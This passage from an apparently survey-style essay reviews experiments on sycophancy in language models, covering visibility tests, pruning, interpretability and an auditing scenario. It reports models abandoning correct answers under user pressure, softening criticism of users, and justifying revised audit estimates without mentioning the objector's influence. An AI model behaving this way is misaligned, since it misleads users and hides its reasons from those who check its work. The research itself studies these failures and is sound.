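The comparison with the friend comes closer to testing the second prediction, because the user will read the answer and the friend won't. A model that tailored its answers to please its reader should shift much more toward the user's view than toward the friend's, but the difference was slight. *BASIL* uses a similar comparison to measure sycophancy, counting only the extra shift when an opinion is the user's rather than another agent's. By that standard, most of the deference here would not count as sycophancy. The comparison is slightly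 imprecise, though, because a user who mentions that a friend chose B may also be leaning toward B, so a model that tailored its answers to please the user might choose B in either case.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a larger effect from changing who holds the opinion. Prompts with "I believe" produced substantially more agreement with wrong answers than prompts with "They believe". This is expected if models favour their reader's views, although a user who writes "they believe" may also be hinting that the belief is mistaken.

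The same paper found that the user's claimed level of expertise made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models weigh evidence, because Shapira and colleagues found that the standing of a professor quoted by the user had a large effect, and a model can't verify either kind of claim. But the two teams tested different models, and newer ones may pay more attention to credentials.

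### When only a grader will see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested visibility directly by changing who would receive the answer while keeping the user's claim the same. Each prompt assigned the request to one of two routes. On one, the user would see the whole response and could reply to it. On the other, the response would go to a private grader, and the user could never see it, retrieve it or infer what it contained. Meaningless tags (A17 and B42) marked the routes, and the researchers swapped the tags' meanings in a second set of prompts so that neither tag could influence the result by itself.

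For each route, they measured how much more often the model gave a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the same question came with no suggestion. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many academic subjects.

The two routes could give the same result because the models ignored the instructions about routes, so the researchers added two checks. In the first, they asked the models who would receive the output, whether the user could see it or reply, and whether correctness or the user's approval would determine the score.

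The second check added a small decision to the factual question. The model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. When RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, the better choice was RELAY if the user would see the response and SAFE if only the grader would. When RELAY was worth 0.3 and SAFE 0.5, SAFE was better in both cases. This version exposes a model that picks RELAY whenever the user will see the response. The second check is more demanding than the first because the model has to use the information about its audience while answering the factual question, not just repeat it when asked.

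The user's suggestion raised the rate of wrong answers by about the same amount whether the user or only the grader would see them. This suggests that a model defers to the user on a fact for some reason other than expecting the user to read the answer.

How relevant this is to accountability depends on another feature of the prompts. On both routes, the prompts told the model that its factual answer would be scored only against a hidden answer key and that the user's reactions would never affect its score or training. This strengthens Shapira and colleagues' argument, because the models kept deferring to the user anyway, which is odd if deference is meant to win approval.

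It is a weakness in a test of the second prediction, though. Nobody told Tetlock's subjects that their partner's opinion of them didn't matter. If the prompt removes the value of approval from both conditions, comparing them cannot show whether visibility matters when approval does have value.

The test also varied visibility without asking the model to justify its answer. The user on the first route could reply, but the model had no reason to expect to be asked for an explanation, and a one-letter answer leaves little to explain. In the human study of mismanagement, announcing an assessment had no effect on the regulators when the announcement was too easy to miss. Shapira and colleagues guarded against that problem better than most, but they announced only that someone would read the answer, which is a weaker form of accountability than facing an audience that asks for reasons.

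The result counts against the idea that the model works out each time who will read the answer and adjusts to that person. It is still compatible with the broader claim that raters taught models to defer. Training doesn't distinguish agreeing with the prompt from agreeing with the reader, so raters could well have produced a habit that operates whether or not anyone will read the answer.

Visibility did matter in Bito and colleagues' fruit votes, where four of six models conformed more on a named ballot. Those votes had no correct answer, and the models weren't told that only correctness counted. Perhaps an audience has more influence when nothing else determines the answer.

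Even on factual questions, the way a rival answer is presented can change how readily a model accepts it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) took questions on which two models disagreed and showed each model the other's answer, either as a follow-up from the user or alongside its own answer so that it could judge between them. Models endorsed the rival answer more often when it came from the user. They were also persuaded more readily by casual remarks than by formally worded critiques, even when the casual remarks gave no reasons.

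Extra information can't explain the second finding, because a remark such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" contains hardly any. The instructions may explain it, since only the formal critiques included an instruction for the model to consider its own earlier analysis before choosing. The first comparison also changes the task as well as the person, because judging two answers side by side differs from replying to someone who has just objected.

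For factual claims, the second prediction has little support. Models respond mainly to the assertion itself, and somewhat more strongly when the user makes it. Telling them that the user won't see the answer makes little difference as long as they are also told that only correctness counts.

### Removing the weights that support deference

If deferring to a user is one case of responding to claims, both should depend on some of the same parts of the network. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. For each model, they gathered 512 examples in which it gave up a correct answer. The user had suggested a wrong option in half the examples and had only doubted the right one in the other half.

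For every weight *w*, they then estimated what would happen to the sycophantic response if they set that weight to zero:

predicted change in ℓ = −*w* (∂ℓ/∂*w*), where ℓ = −log P(response | prompt)

A positive value means removing the weight should make the response less likely. The researchers averaged this value over the 512 examples, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights. None of the examples they used to select these weights contained a claim from an outside source.

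The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer under four kinds of influence, before and after the pruning. The last column for each model shows the unpruned model's results with an added instruction not to be overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims are correct.

| What the user does | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Llama, instructed | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned | Qwen, instructed |
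|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% |
| Expresses a wish | 57.7% | 38.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 31.9% |
| Gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 70.1% |

Pruning reduced all four kinds of deference, including deference to forms of pressure that were absent from the examples. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size and location to zero changed almost nothing. The pruned models also scored close to the originals on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming, so the pruning had not simply damaged them.

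Pruning made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right and the model wrong. The measure was the rise in an answer's log-odds after someone asserted it. In Llama, a reliable source giving the correct answer raised that answer's log-odds by 6.14 before pruning and 2.86 afterwards, a fall of 53 percent. The effect of a user's wrong answer fell by only 35 percent, from 5.59 to 3.63, so pruning weakened Llama's response to useful correction more than its deference to users' errors. The results were better in Qwen, where the effect of a reliable correction fell by 25 percent and that of a user's wrong answer by 42 percent.

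The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. Of the weights selected this way, 38.8 percent were among the original 1,000 in Llama and 30.2 percent in Qwen. A selection based on recalling facts, with no added claims, shared about 1 percent. When they repeated the original selection with a fresh sample of examples, 84.7 percent of the weights matched in Llama and 69.9 percent in Qwen. The overlap between deferring to users and believing sources is a little under half of those repeat-selection figures.

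So the two behaviours share a substantial part of their mechanism, but not most of it. The overlap doesn't show which behaviour explains the other. Shapira and colleagues take it as a sign that sycophancy is a useful process gone wrong, but the same overlap would appear if training on raters' approval had strengthened a model's general readiness to accept whatever answer its prompt asserts.

The results for wishes are harder to reconcile with their account. In these prompts, the user wrote something like "I really want the answer to be B" or said that B would make their argument work. Wanting an answer is not evidence that it is true, so a model that revised its answers only in response to evidence would ignore the wish. Llama switched to the user's answer as often when the user wished for it as when the user believed it, and Qwen switched much more often for wishes.

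Some of the models' deference to the user's wishes may be obedience, since one prompt came close to asking for the answer ("I'd be pleased if you said B"). The instruction against being too agreeable nearly eliminated this deference in Llama but hardly reduced its deference to arguments. At least in Llama, then, pleasing the user and believing the user appear to be partly separate. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the newer models in the visibility test.

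In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's stated opinion passes through three small models. A language model processes text in layers, where components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran each question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. They then copied a head's activity from the run without the suggestion into the run with the suggestion, and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

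In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. Switching off a few of the early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement with the user and barely reduced accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads were not just copying a letter.

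This sequence fits the idea that the model takes in the opinion as information and then uses it to look for an answer. Chen and colleagues never attributed the opinion to anyone but the user, so the result doesn't show that users get no special treatment. They also found that the process changes when the user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten heads were then the same, and several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Factual sycophancy may therefore involve at least two processes, one for claims and one for bare disapproval. The 512 examples in the pruning experiment included both claims and bare disapproval.

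### When the answer is a judgment of the user

In one of the forum posts that Li and colleagues used, a juror recognises the defendant as an unpleasant acquaintance from college, tells nobody, and presses the other jurors until the man gets 18 years in prison. A model asked to evaluate the juror's actions called them highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the same post came from the user, the model suggested that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the model also had the information that the user had been feeling sad, it remarked that the user had kept calm and said that feelings about the outcome were natural.

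Across 200 posts about personal conflicts, models dropped many of their criticisms of the narrator when the post came from the user. The share dropped ranged from 27.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6 percent. Models rarely became critical of a narrator they had not criticized before. GPT-5 did so in 3.5 percent of such cases, Llama in 4.0 percent and Claude in none. These lower rates rest on few cases. Claude had already criticized the narrator in 94 percent of the posts, which left only twelve where it could become critical, and Llama's 4 percent is one post out of 25.

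Chance variation in the prompt could account for only a small part of the gap in the main result. The researchers asked for each model's independent judgment in five different wordings and took the majority verdict. On average, 88 to 97 percent of the wordings gave that verdict, depending on the model.

A systematic difference between the prompts could explain more. Only the third-party prompts asked for a judgment, and GPT-4.1, which labelled the replies, had to count any reply without blame as finding no fault. It may therefore have given some replies that label only because the prompt hadn't asked for a judgment. The posts come from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, so some of them presumably contain that question, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

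In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum, and their main comparisons always asked for a verdict. They rewrote each dilemma as a first-person account ending in "Am I at fault?" and as a story about "the main person". These rewrites changed 24.3 percent of the original verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits such as a different location. Point of view therefore seems to affect judgment even when the model has to give a verdict. But the rewrites also removed the forum's characteristic language, and the rate of change does not show whether the models became kinder to narrators who spoke for themselves.

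Changing how the task was presented had an even larger effect. On a smaller sample, the researchers tried three presentations, one of which gave the dilemma with no instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three only 35.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for an evaluation with one that doesn't, so this difference in presentation probably explains some of the gap they found.

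Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also inserted short remarks for or against the narrator. When narrators added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong, the models often blamed them more. A remark that most people thought the narrator had overreacted also increased blame. If the models simply sided with the narrator, the first remark would have reduced blame. When they must deliver a verdict, models seem to give other people's opinions more weight than the narrator's self-defence, much as they gave a textbook more weight than the user.

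The best answer to the objection about requests comes from the other half of Li and colleagues' experiment, which is about opinions. They took 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions and classified the replies as agreement, disagreement or a mixture of the two, with a separate category for replies that took no position.

Llama had disagreed outright with about 62 of the posts when it commented on them as an anonymous person's opinion. When the same opinions came from the user, it partly agreed with 46.8 percent of them, or about 29. The figure was 17.6 percent for Claude and 13.2 percent for GPT-4o. The lack of a request for comment can explain why a model drops a criticism, but it does not easily explain why the model partly agrees with an opinion it had rejected entirely. The models almost never moved from disagreement to full agreement.

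Models also moved from mixed views to full agreement in 39.5 percent of cases for Llama, 14.4 percent for Claude and 9.6 percent for GPT-4o. These shifts are more ambiguous, because a model can turn a mixed reply into agreement just by leaving out its criticisms. GPT-5 more often took no position, which happened in 23.5 percent of cases where its independent view had been mixed.

### What the user's emotional state changes

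Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. In these comparisons, both versions of the prompt present the post as the user's own and neither asks for an evaluation, so a difference in requests can't have caused the result.

On the posts about personal conflicts, each of the seven emotional states made the models withhold criticism more often on average. Loneliness added 12.9 percentage points, distress 10.3 and joy 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Claude and Llama changed least when the system prompt described the user's emotional state. But when users mentioned their distress in an earlier message, Claude withheld criticism 16 points more often.

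A user's loneliness is not evidence about whether the user treated a friend badly, yet it changes what the model tells that user. The result therefore doesn't fit a model that changes its judgment only in response to claims about the case.

A tendency to spare only vulnerable people would not explain why models also spared cheerful ones. More than half of the effect of loneliness also appears with joy, so a good part of it may come from having any personal information about the user. The experiment had no condition with a neutral fact, such as that the user had recently moved house, which would have separated these explanations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that unrelated personal conversation made models a little more agreeable.

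On the unpopular opinions, negative emotions mostly led models to avoid taking a position. When told the user was angry, GPT-4o switched from disagreeing to taking no position 63.2 percentage points more often than without that information, though it had initially disagreed with only about 38 posts. When the user was sad, lonely, distressed or angry, models were generally less likely to agree fully with opinions on which they had mixed views. When models avoided a position, they commented on how heated online discussions can get, restated the opinion more vaguely, assured users that their feelings were valid, or asked open-ended questions that led away from the claim.

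Tetlock's model doesn't predict this. When people in his experiments knew their audience's views, they moved toward them, whereas these language models backed away from the subject. That looks more like tact. A user who has just said they feel lonely may in effect be asking for comfort rather than a verdict, and a friend might reasonably respond the same way, at least at first. Avoiding the subject is still a problem if the user needed to hear the criticism.

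The evidence therefore suggests that models' judgments of the user depend partly on the audience. Models soften their judgment of a person when they are addressing that person, and soften it further when they have information about the person's feelings. Part of the difference comes from what the prompts ask for. The user could also read the reply in every condition, so the experiment doesn't establish that the prospect of being read causes the softening. Applying the private-grader test to posts like the juror's, and requesting the verdict in the same way on both routes, would address this directly.

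### Whether these are separate behaviours

Shapira and colleagues tested whether pruning models to defer less on facts also made them less inclined to spare the user's feelings, as it should if the two were one behaviour. They found no consistent effect. Average positivity in feedback on users' work went from 49.4 to 49.9 percent in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 percent in Qwen. Removing random weights changed these averages by about four or five points, so neither difference is good evidence of an effect. On a test of open-ended advice, the rate of validating and otherwise accommodating users fell by less than two points in both models. But that rate started above 90 percent, so close to the maximum that a moderate change in the underlying tendency might not show.

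Work on models' internal activity also mostly suggests that sycophancy is several behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) could increase or reduce undue agreement and undue praise independently of each other. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by its supposed motive. Across 948 situations, they instructed Gemma 2, an open Google model, to play a character that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A simple classifier could identify the character perfectly using the model's activity from layer 14 onward, although the replies were hard to tell apart.

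This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since different instructions would produce different activity in a model anyway. When the researchers removed the characters and used situations to create the pressure instead, the classifier was still right 96.7 percent of the time, but the situations also differed in wording. All three versions shared a dominant pattern of activity and most of their attention heads. A model that can play a character seeking approval does not necessarily seek approval when it answers a user normally.

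Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on a fact with giving way on an opinion. In their opinion examples, the model first took a neutral position, then either kept to it or endorsed the user's view after the user objected. They trained a classifier to recognise factual sycophancy from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the opinion examples, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

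In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.91 on new factual examples but 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.98 on the factual examples and 0.91 on opinions. The researchers also calculated the direction in each model's activity that makes each kind of sycophancy more likely. The two directions were similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84, where 1 means identical) and almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Adjusting the two directions separately in Llama reduced sycophantic answers on opinions to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent when adjusting a single combined direction.

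Endorsing a user's opinion is not quite the same as sparing the user criticism, but it is more similar to that than accepting a false fact is. The results for Llama agree with the pruning experiment, which used the same model and found that factual deference could fall while flattery did not change. None of these studies pruned Gemma 3, where accepting false facts and endorsing opinions look much more like a single behavior. In that model, a treatment for factual deference might also reduce agreement with opinions.

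## Experiments that give the model something to gain from approval

In Tetlock's theory, people shift toward their audience's views because they want its approval. In the prompts described so far, a model could gain at most a pleased user by agreeing, and models in the private-grader test were told that pleasing the user would earn them nothing. Other experiments give the model a stake, such as a promotion, or look in its choices and internal activity for signs of a wish to please.

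### What would count as a social motive

Like the critics who trace artificial sycophancy to training and design, Germani and Spitale (2026) hold in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that models have no motives, so they would expect no experiment to find a social one. They prefer to call models complacent, meaning that they tend to let a user's claims stand. Researchers could measure complacency by how often a model accepts a false premise or offers an unrequested correction.

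This argument assumes that models have no motives, so it settles the question by definition. The word "complacent" also fits only part of the evidence. A merely complacent model would go along with anyone who spoke up, but models give more weight to a textbook than to a user, and the result of the audit experiment below depends heavily on who objects.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that an emotion is defined by what it does, a standard that evidence could meet. They require the state to change how the system works for a time, including what it attends to, how fast it decides and what it is ready to do. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and they accept that a threatened group can have a collective fear that no single member has.

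By a similar standard, a motive to win approval would be a state that leads a model to do whatever gains approval in the circumstances. Such a model would agree with a boss who calls a figure too high and just as readily with one who calls it too low. It would agree less when it could not gain approval, and it would sacrifice something else, such as accuracy, to gain it. It would also seek approval in ways other than agreeing, such as giving praise or appearing diligent. A model with only a habit of agreeing might agree with the boss in both cases, but it would have no reason to behave in these other ways.

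### An auditor whose estimate is challenged

Wang gave models the role of a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. The model had to estimate a balance such as the allowance for doubtful accounts, the sum a company sets aside in case customers don't pay. In one case management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. A smaller allowance makes profits look larger, so management benefits from the lower figure. Wang put every estimate on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the audit team's range.

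When management gave only an explanation, the models' average estimates were between 83 and 100. Three supporting documents lowered the averages by 9 to 70 points, so the models did respond to evidence.

Next, someone objected that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason. The objector was the engagement partner who runs the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings and 9,050 challenged or control trials. The table shows the average change in the estimate for six settings. In each cell, the first number is the change after "too high" and the second is the change after "too low".

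| Model | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
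| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

In nine of the twelve settings, the partner moved the average estimate significantly more than a neutral request to confirm it did. The peer and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it. Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

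The direction in which a model revised its estimate is better evidence of its motive than the size of the revision, because a model trying to please the partner would have moved both up and down. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely upward, which is the cautious direction for an auditor. GPT-6 Sol at low effort raised its estimate in 36 percent of trials when the partner called it too low, and never lowered it when the partner called it too high.

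Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and the reasoning version of Qwen did move both ways for the partner. Sonnet looks most like a subordinate, since it nearly always gave way to the partner and hardly ever to a peer. But Gemma moved about as far for the outside reviewer as for the partner. Wang included this reviewer as someone outside the firm with no stake in the result, and concludes that models' responses depend on whether the objector has an interest in the outcome. That would fit models that weigh claims by their credibility. But a quality reviewer can find fault with an auditor's work, so a person in the model's position might well care about that reviewer's opinion.

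Credibility doesn't fully explain the response to the CFO either. A CFO who calls the estimate too low is arguing against the company's own figure, which should make the objection more believable. Gemma with reasoning raised its estimate in every such trial, by 71 points on average, but Opus and Sonnet ignored the CFO whether the objection was that the estimate was too low or too high. They behaved as if they had a rule against taking the client's word for anything. Auditing standards similarly don't count a client's unsupported opinion as evidence.

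After revising an estimate, models usually justified the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the objector in only a minority of cases. A reader of their written reasons would therefore not have noticed the objector's influence.

### The career hint

In some trials the partner added that promotions were near and that the model's "name is the front runner". The CFO instead added that the company would soon be recruiting an associate controller and had been impressed by the model's work. Wang compared both additions with a filler sentence of similar length, such as a note that a team meeting had moved to Thursday.

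The hints never made models more compliant. Compared with the filler, they reduced movement toward the objector's view by 5.8 points on average. They also raised the share of answers that named a threat to independence by 59 percentage points, and models chose to refer the matter to a manager or partner more often, by 41 points.

The average reduction in movement depends heavily on one setting. Gemma with reasoning moved 31.9 points less with a hint than with the filler, nearly half of the total reduction across settings. In six other settings, the reduction was under three points. In some of those, there was little movement left to reduce because the model already moved less with the filler than with a bare objection.

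Both hints also contain praise, which may be enough to produce the effect. Wang's first filler for the partner mentioned that the working papers were in good order, and this alone made models yield less. Compared with that sentence, the hints made models yield significantly less in only four settings. It is also unclear why praise has this effect. A model that weighs evidence could take praise as a sign that its first estimate was sound, while a model that seeks approval would already have some and so have less reason to yield.

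Models treated the two hints differently. Opus named a threat to its independence in every answer that followed the job hint and in none that followed the promotion hint. In one answer after the job hint, it called the remark "a self-interest threat to my independence" and planned to report it. The accounting profession's code of ethics makes the same distinction, listing employment with a client as a threat to independence but not promotion within the firm.

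The studies of human auditors that Wang cites found a different pattern. In a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort, auditors were more willing to approve a materially misstated balance when a superior told them to, but peer pressure had no significant effect. Other studies found that client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although some proposed larger ones when the pressure became excessive. A 2024 study found that career concerns made auditors more cautious about important clients, contrary to the traditional view that career inducements make them yield.

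People yielded to superiors by approving doubtful accounts, but when the GPT-6 models and Opus yielded, they almost always moved toward caution. The comparison is loose because no human auditors did Wang's task, and the peer pressure in the 2001 experiment came from what colleagues seemed to expect, not from an explicit request.

### Why resisting the hint settles little

A model can turn down a bribe in a story because it has learned what a good auditor would say. Its pretraining text presumably included codes of ethics, textbooks and exam questions in which the right response to a job offer from a client is to report it. A student who gives that answer in an exam shows that they know the rule, but they may still want a job.

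The model may also report the hint to win approval from someone other than the CFO. Raters would probably score an honest auditor above a corrupt one, so a model that had learned to please raters would report the hint even if that disappointed the CFO. The result therefore counts against the model trying to please the characters in the scenario, but not against it trying to please whoever evaluates its answer.

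The promotion hint offers a partial check, because Opus and Sonnet almost never described it as a threat and so were probably not reciting a rule. Their estimates still moved less than with the filler. But these are among the models in which praise could explain the whole reduction. Wang accepts that the design can show whose objection matters but not why. The experiment also used only one fictional client and a single push per trial, and neither hint was an explicit offer in exchange for a different estimate.

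Promised rewards do affect models in other tasks. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable when repeated, and they predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session. Promising $1,000 for completing a task, or threatening punishment, raised the ratings and made models choose that task more often.

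Demotivating messages, such as one presenting the task as meaningless, made answers shorter and worse, but rewards and encouragement improved answers for only some models. A model can choose the paid task by copying what people in its training text would do, without the money affecting it in any other way. But a model that was already doing its best wouldn't improve either, so the uneven results don't prove that models lack the motivation they state.

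### Compromise between partners

People who work together often compromise, and how they do so can show whether they are responding to each other. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents, all run on Llama 3.3 70B, a task that 764 people had done in an earlier study. Players chose one of nine locations. Locations further along offered larger rewards but a higher risk of a predator attack, which lost the player points. After 120 rounds alone, they played 60 rounds in pairs. Each player predicted their partner's choice and then made their own, and both received the result for the midpoint between the two choices. The researchers had given each agent a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking personality.

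In both groups the cautious partner became bolder and the bold one more cautious. To measure how much the partner mattered, the researchers fitted a weight *w* to each player's choices:

value of a location = *w* × (closeness to the partner's predicted choice) + (1 − *w*) × (the player's own preference)

A player with a *w* of 0 ignores the partner, and one with a *w* of 1 simply follows the partner. This formula applies only when *w* is zero or more, and a separate one with negative weights describes players who move the opposite way. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42 percent of agents had a weight of zero or less.

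The larger difference was in how pairs reached a compromise. People tended to move closer when their partner had just done so. The agents showed no detectable tendency to do this, and the distance between partners affected their next move about a fifth as much as it affected people's. Agents also gained more points from pairing than people did (2.44 per round against 1.44), so the payoffs may explain much of their movement.

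After each round, players divided the credit or blame. People whose choices gave more weight to their partner also tended to judge responsibility less in their own favour. In agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between partners. Concern for the partner seems to connect people's choices with their judgments, but it did not do so in the agents, if they had any. The study tested only one model, released in 2024, and the personalities assigned to it may have made it less responsive. Another limitation is that the task measures consideration for a partner, which someone can show without wanting approval.

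### Being kind and looking kind

A speaker who cares about approval considers how an answer makes them look as well as how it makes the listener feel. Yoon and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model of polite speech that separates these two concerns. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits that model to the choices of language models.

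Suppose someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose from eight phrases, made up of four descriptions and their negations. Each phrase *u* has a value

*U*(*u*) = ω₁ log P(*s* | *u*) + ω₂ E(*s* | *u*) + ω₃ log P(φ | *u*)

where *s* is the number of stars the speaker really thinks the cake deserves. The first term measures how likely the listener is to infer that number, so ω₁ is the weight on being informative. The second is the average number of stars that the listener will infer, and since people like to hear that their cake is good, ω₂ is the weight on being kind.

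The third term represents the speaker's wish to appear to have a certain balance φ between honesty and kindness, where 0 is purely kind and 1 is purely informative. P(φ | *u*) is the probability that the listener infers this balance from the phrase, so ω₃ is the weight on looking good. The speaker picks each phrase with probability proportional to exp(α*U*), which favors higher-valued phrases, and a larger α makes the choice more consistent.

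This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the speaker's concern for appearances. A listener who hears "terrible" has an 80 percent chance of inferring one star and forms an average impression of 1.2 stars. The figures are 30 percent and 2.3 stars for "not amazing", and 1 percent and 4.8 stars for "amazing". If information and kindness each have a weight of 0.5, the three phrases have values of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.10 respectively, so the speaker favours "not amazing". With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the speaker favours "terrible", and with 0.2 and 0.8 "amazing". Indirect phrases can also help a speaker look good, because "not amazing" shows the baker that the speaker is trying to spare their feelings.

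In the human data, the weight on looking good was 0.62 for people told to be informative, 0.44 for those told to be kind and 0.54 for those told to be both. Murthy and colleagues gave similar instructions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' weights on looking good moved in interpretable directions, and further than people's had. Without these instructions, models that reasoned before answering projected a more informative image than those that didn't, by about 0.2 on the scale of φ. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning usually makes models less likely to adopt a user's suggestion.

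The researchers had proposed that sycophancy would appear as a high weight on looking kind and low weights on being informative and actually being kind. Every family of models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, but that is close to telling them to flatter. The researchers did not test whether models that show the pattern without such an instruction are also the ones that agree with users' false claims.

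A weight on looking good summarises a speaker's choices without identifying what produced them. In one version of the task, the model predicts what a named person would be most likely to say about the cake. A model that predicts people well would reproduce their concern for appearances even if it had no concern for its own. The other two versions address the model as the speaker or as an assistant, but the main results average over all three, so they can't show whether models put more weight on looking good when they speak for themselves.

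Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the weights changed in two small open models during further training on preference data. Models trained on HH-RLHF gave kindness more weight than models trained on a synthetic dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions. Still, the starting model made more difference than the dataset, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training. This suggests that raters adjust an existing balance. However, both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so part of that balance may come from earlier feedback rather than pretraining.

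### Training a model to doubt itself

Researchers can try to make a model behave like someone who needs approval, instead of offering the model approval. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves organise their reactions, and chose three pairs of beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

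For each belief, the researchers trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as someone with that belief might react. The reactions hardly ever named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire about what a person would do, notice or remember in other situations. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, all ten models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters) chose the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

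They also tested behaviour in three of these models, training Llama 3.1 8B three times from different random seeds. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between models trained to believe they were incapable and models trained to believe they were capable.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B, three runs | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after pushback | +37.3, +11.3, +47.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
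| Stops trying after hearing that it is wrong | +12.8, +13.9, +12.3 | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| Answers "I don't know" | +6.8, +7.1, +8.7 | +15.8 | +11.9 |

Self-doubt made Llama much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected, but it did not have this effect on Qwen or Gemma. All three became more likely to stop trying and to say they didn't know, even on questions they could answer correctly, so Qwen and Gemma had also acquired something like self-doubt.

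The belief in being unlovable is closer to a need for approval. It raised the rate at which Llama changed its answers after pushback by 27 to 37 points, but the belief in being worthless also raised it, by 19 to 23. Any negative view of itself seems to have made Llama easier to sway. The beliefs again hardly affected Qwen and Gemma.

Wu and colleagues had expected the unlovable models to conform most to a wrong answer suggested by the user, but conformity did not differ consistently within any of the three pairs of models. When a user said they liked a text, this did sway the unlovable models' ratings of it more than the lovable models', by 0.07 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale. In four of the five comparisons, however, the difference between the incapable and capable models was larger. Similarly, in the 1989 experiment, social anxiety did not predict which people shifted toward their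 partner.

When the researchers put the belief in the prompt instead of training the models on it, they saw the same effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, although these tasks did not include changing an answer after pushback. The training may therefore have taught the models to play a certain kind of person. Even so, the training results show that a model can apply a view of itself to tasks that were never mentioned in its training.

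### Emotion concepts inside a model

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has a motive or is imitating one well, so some researchers look inside the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result, called an emotion vector, is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to that emotion.

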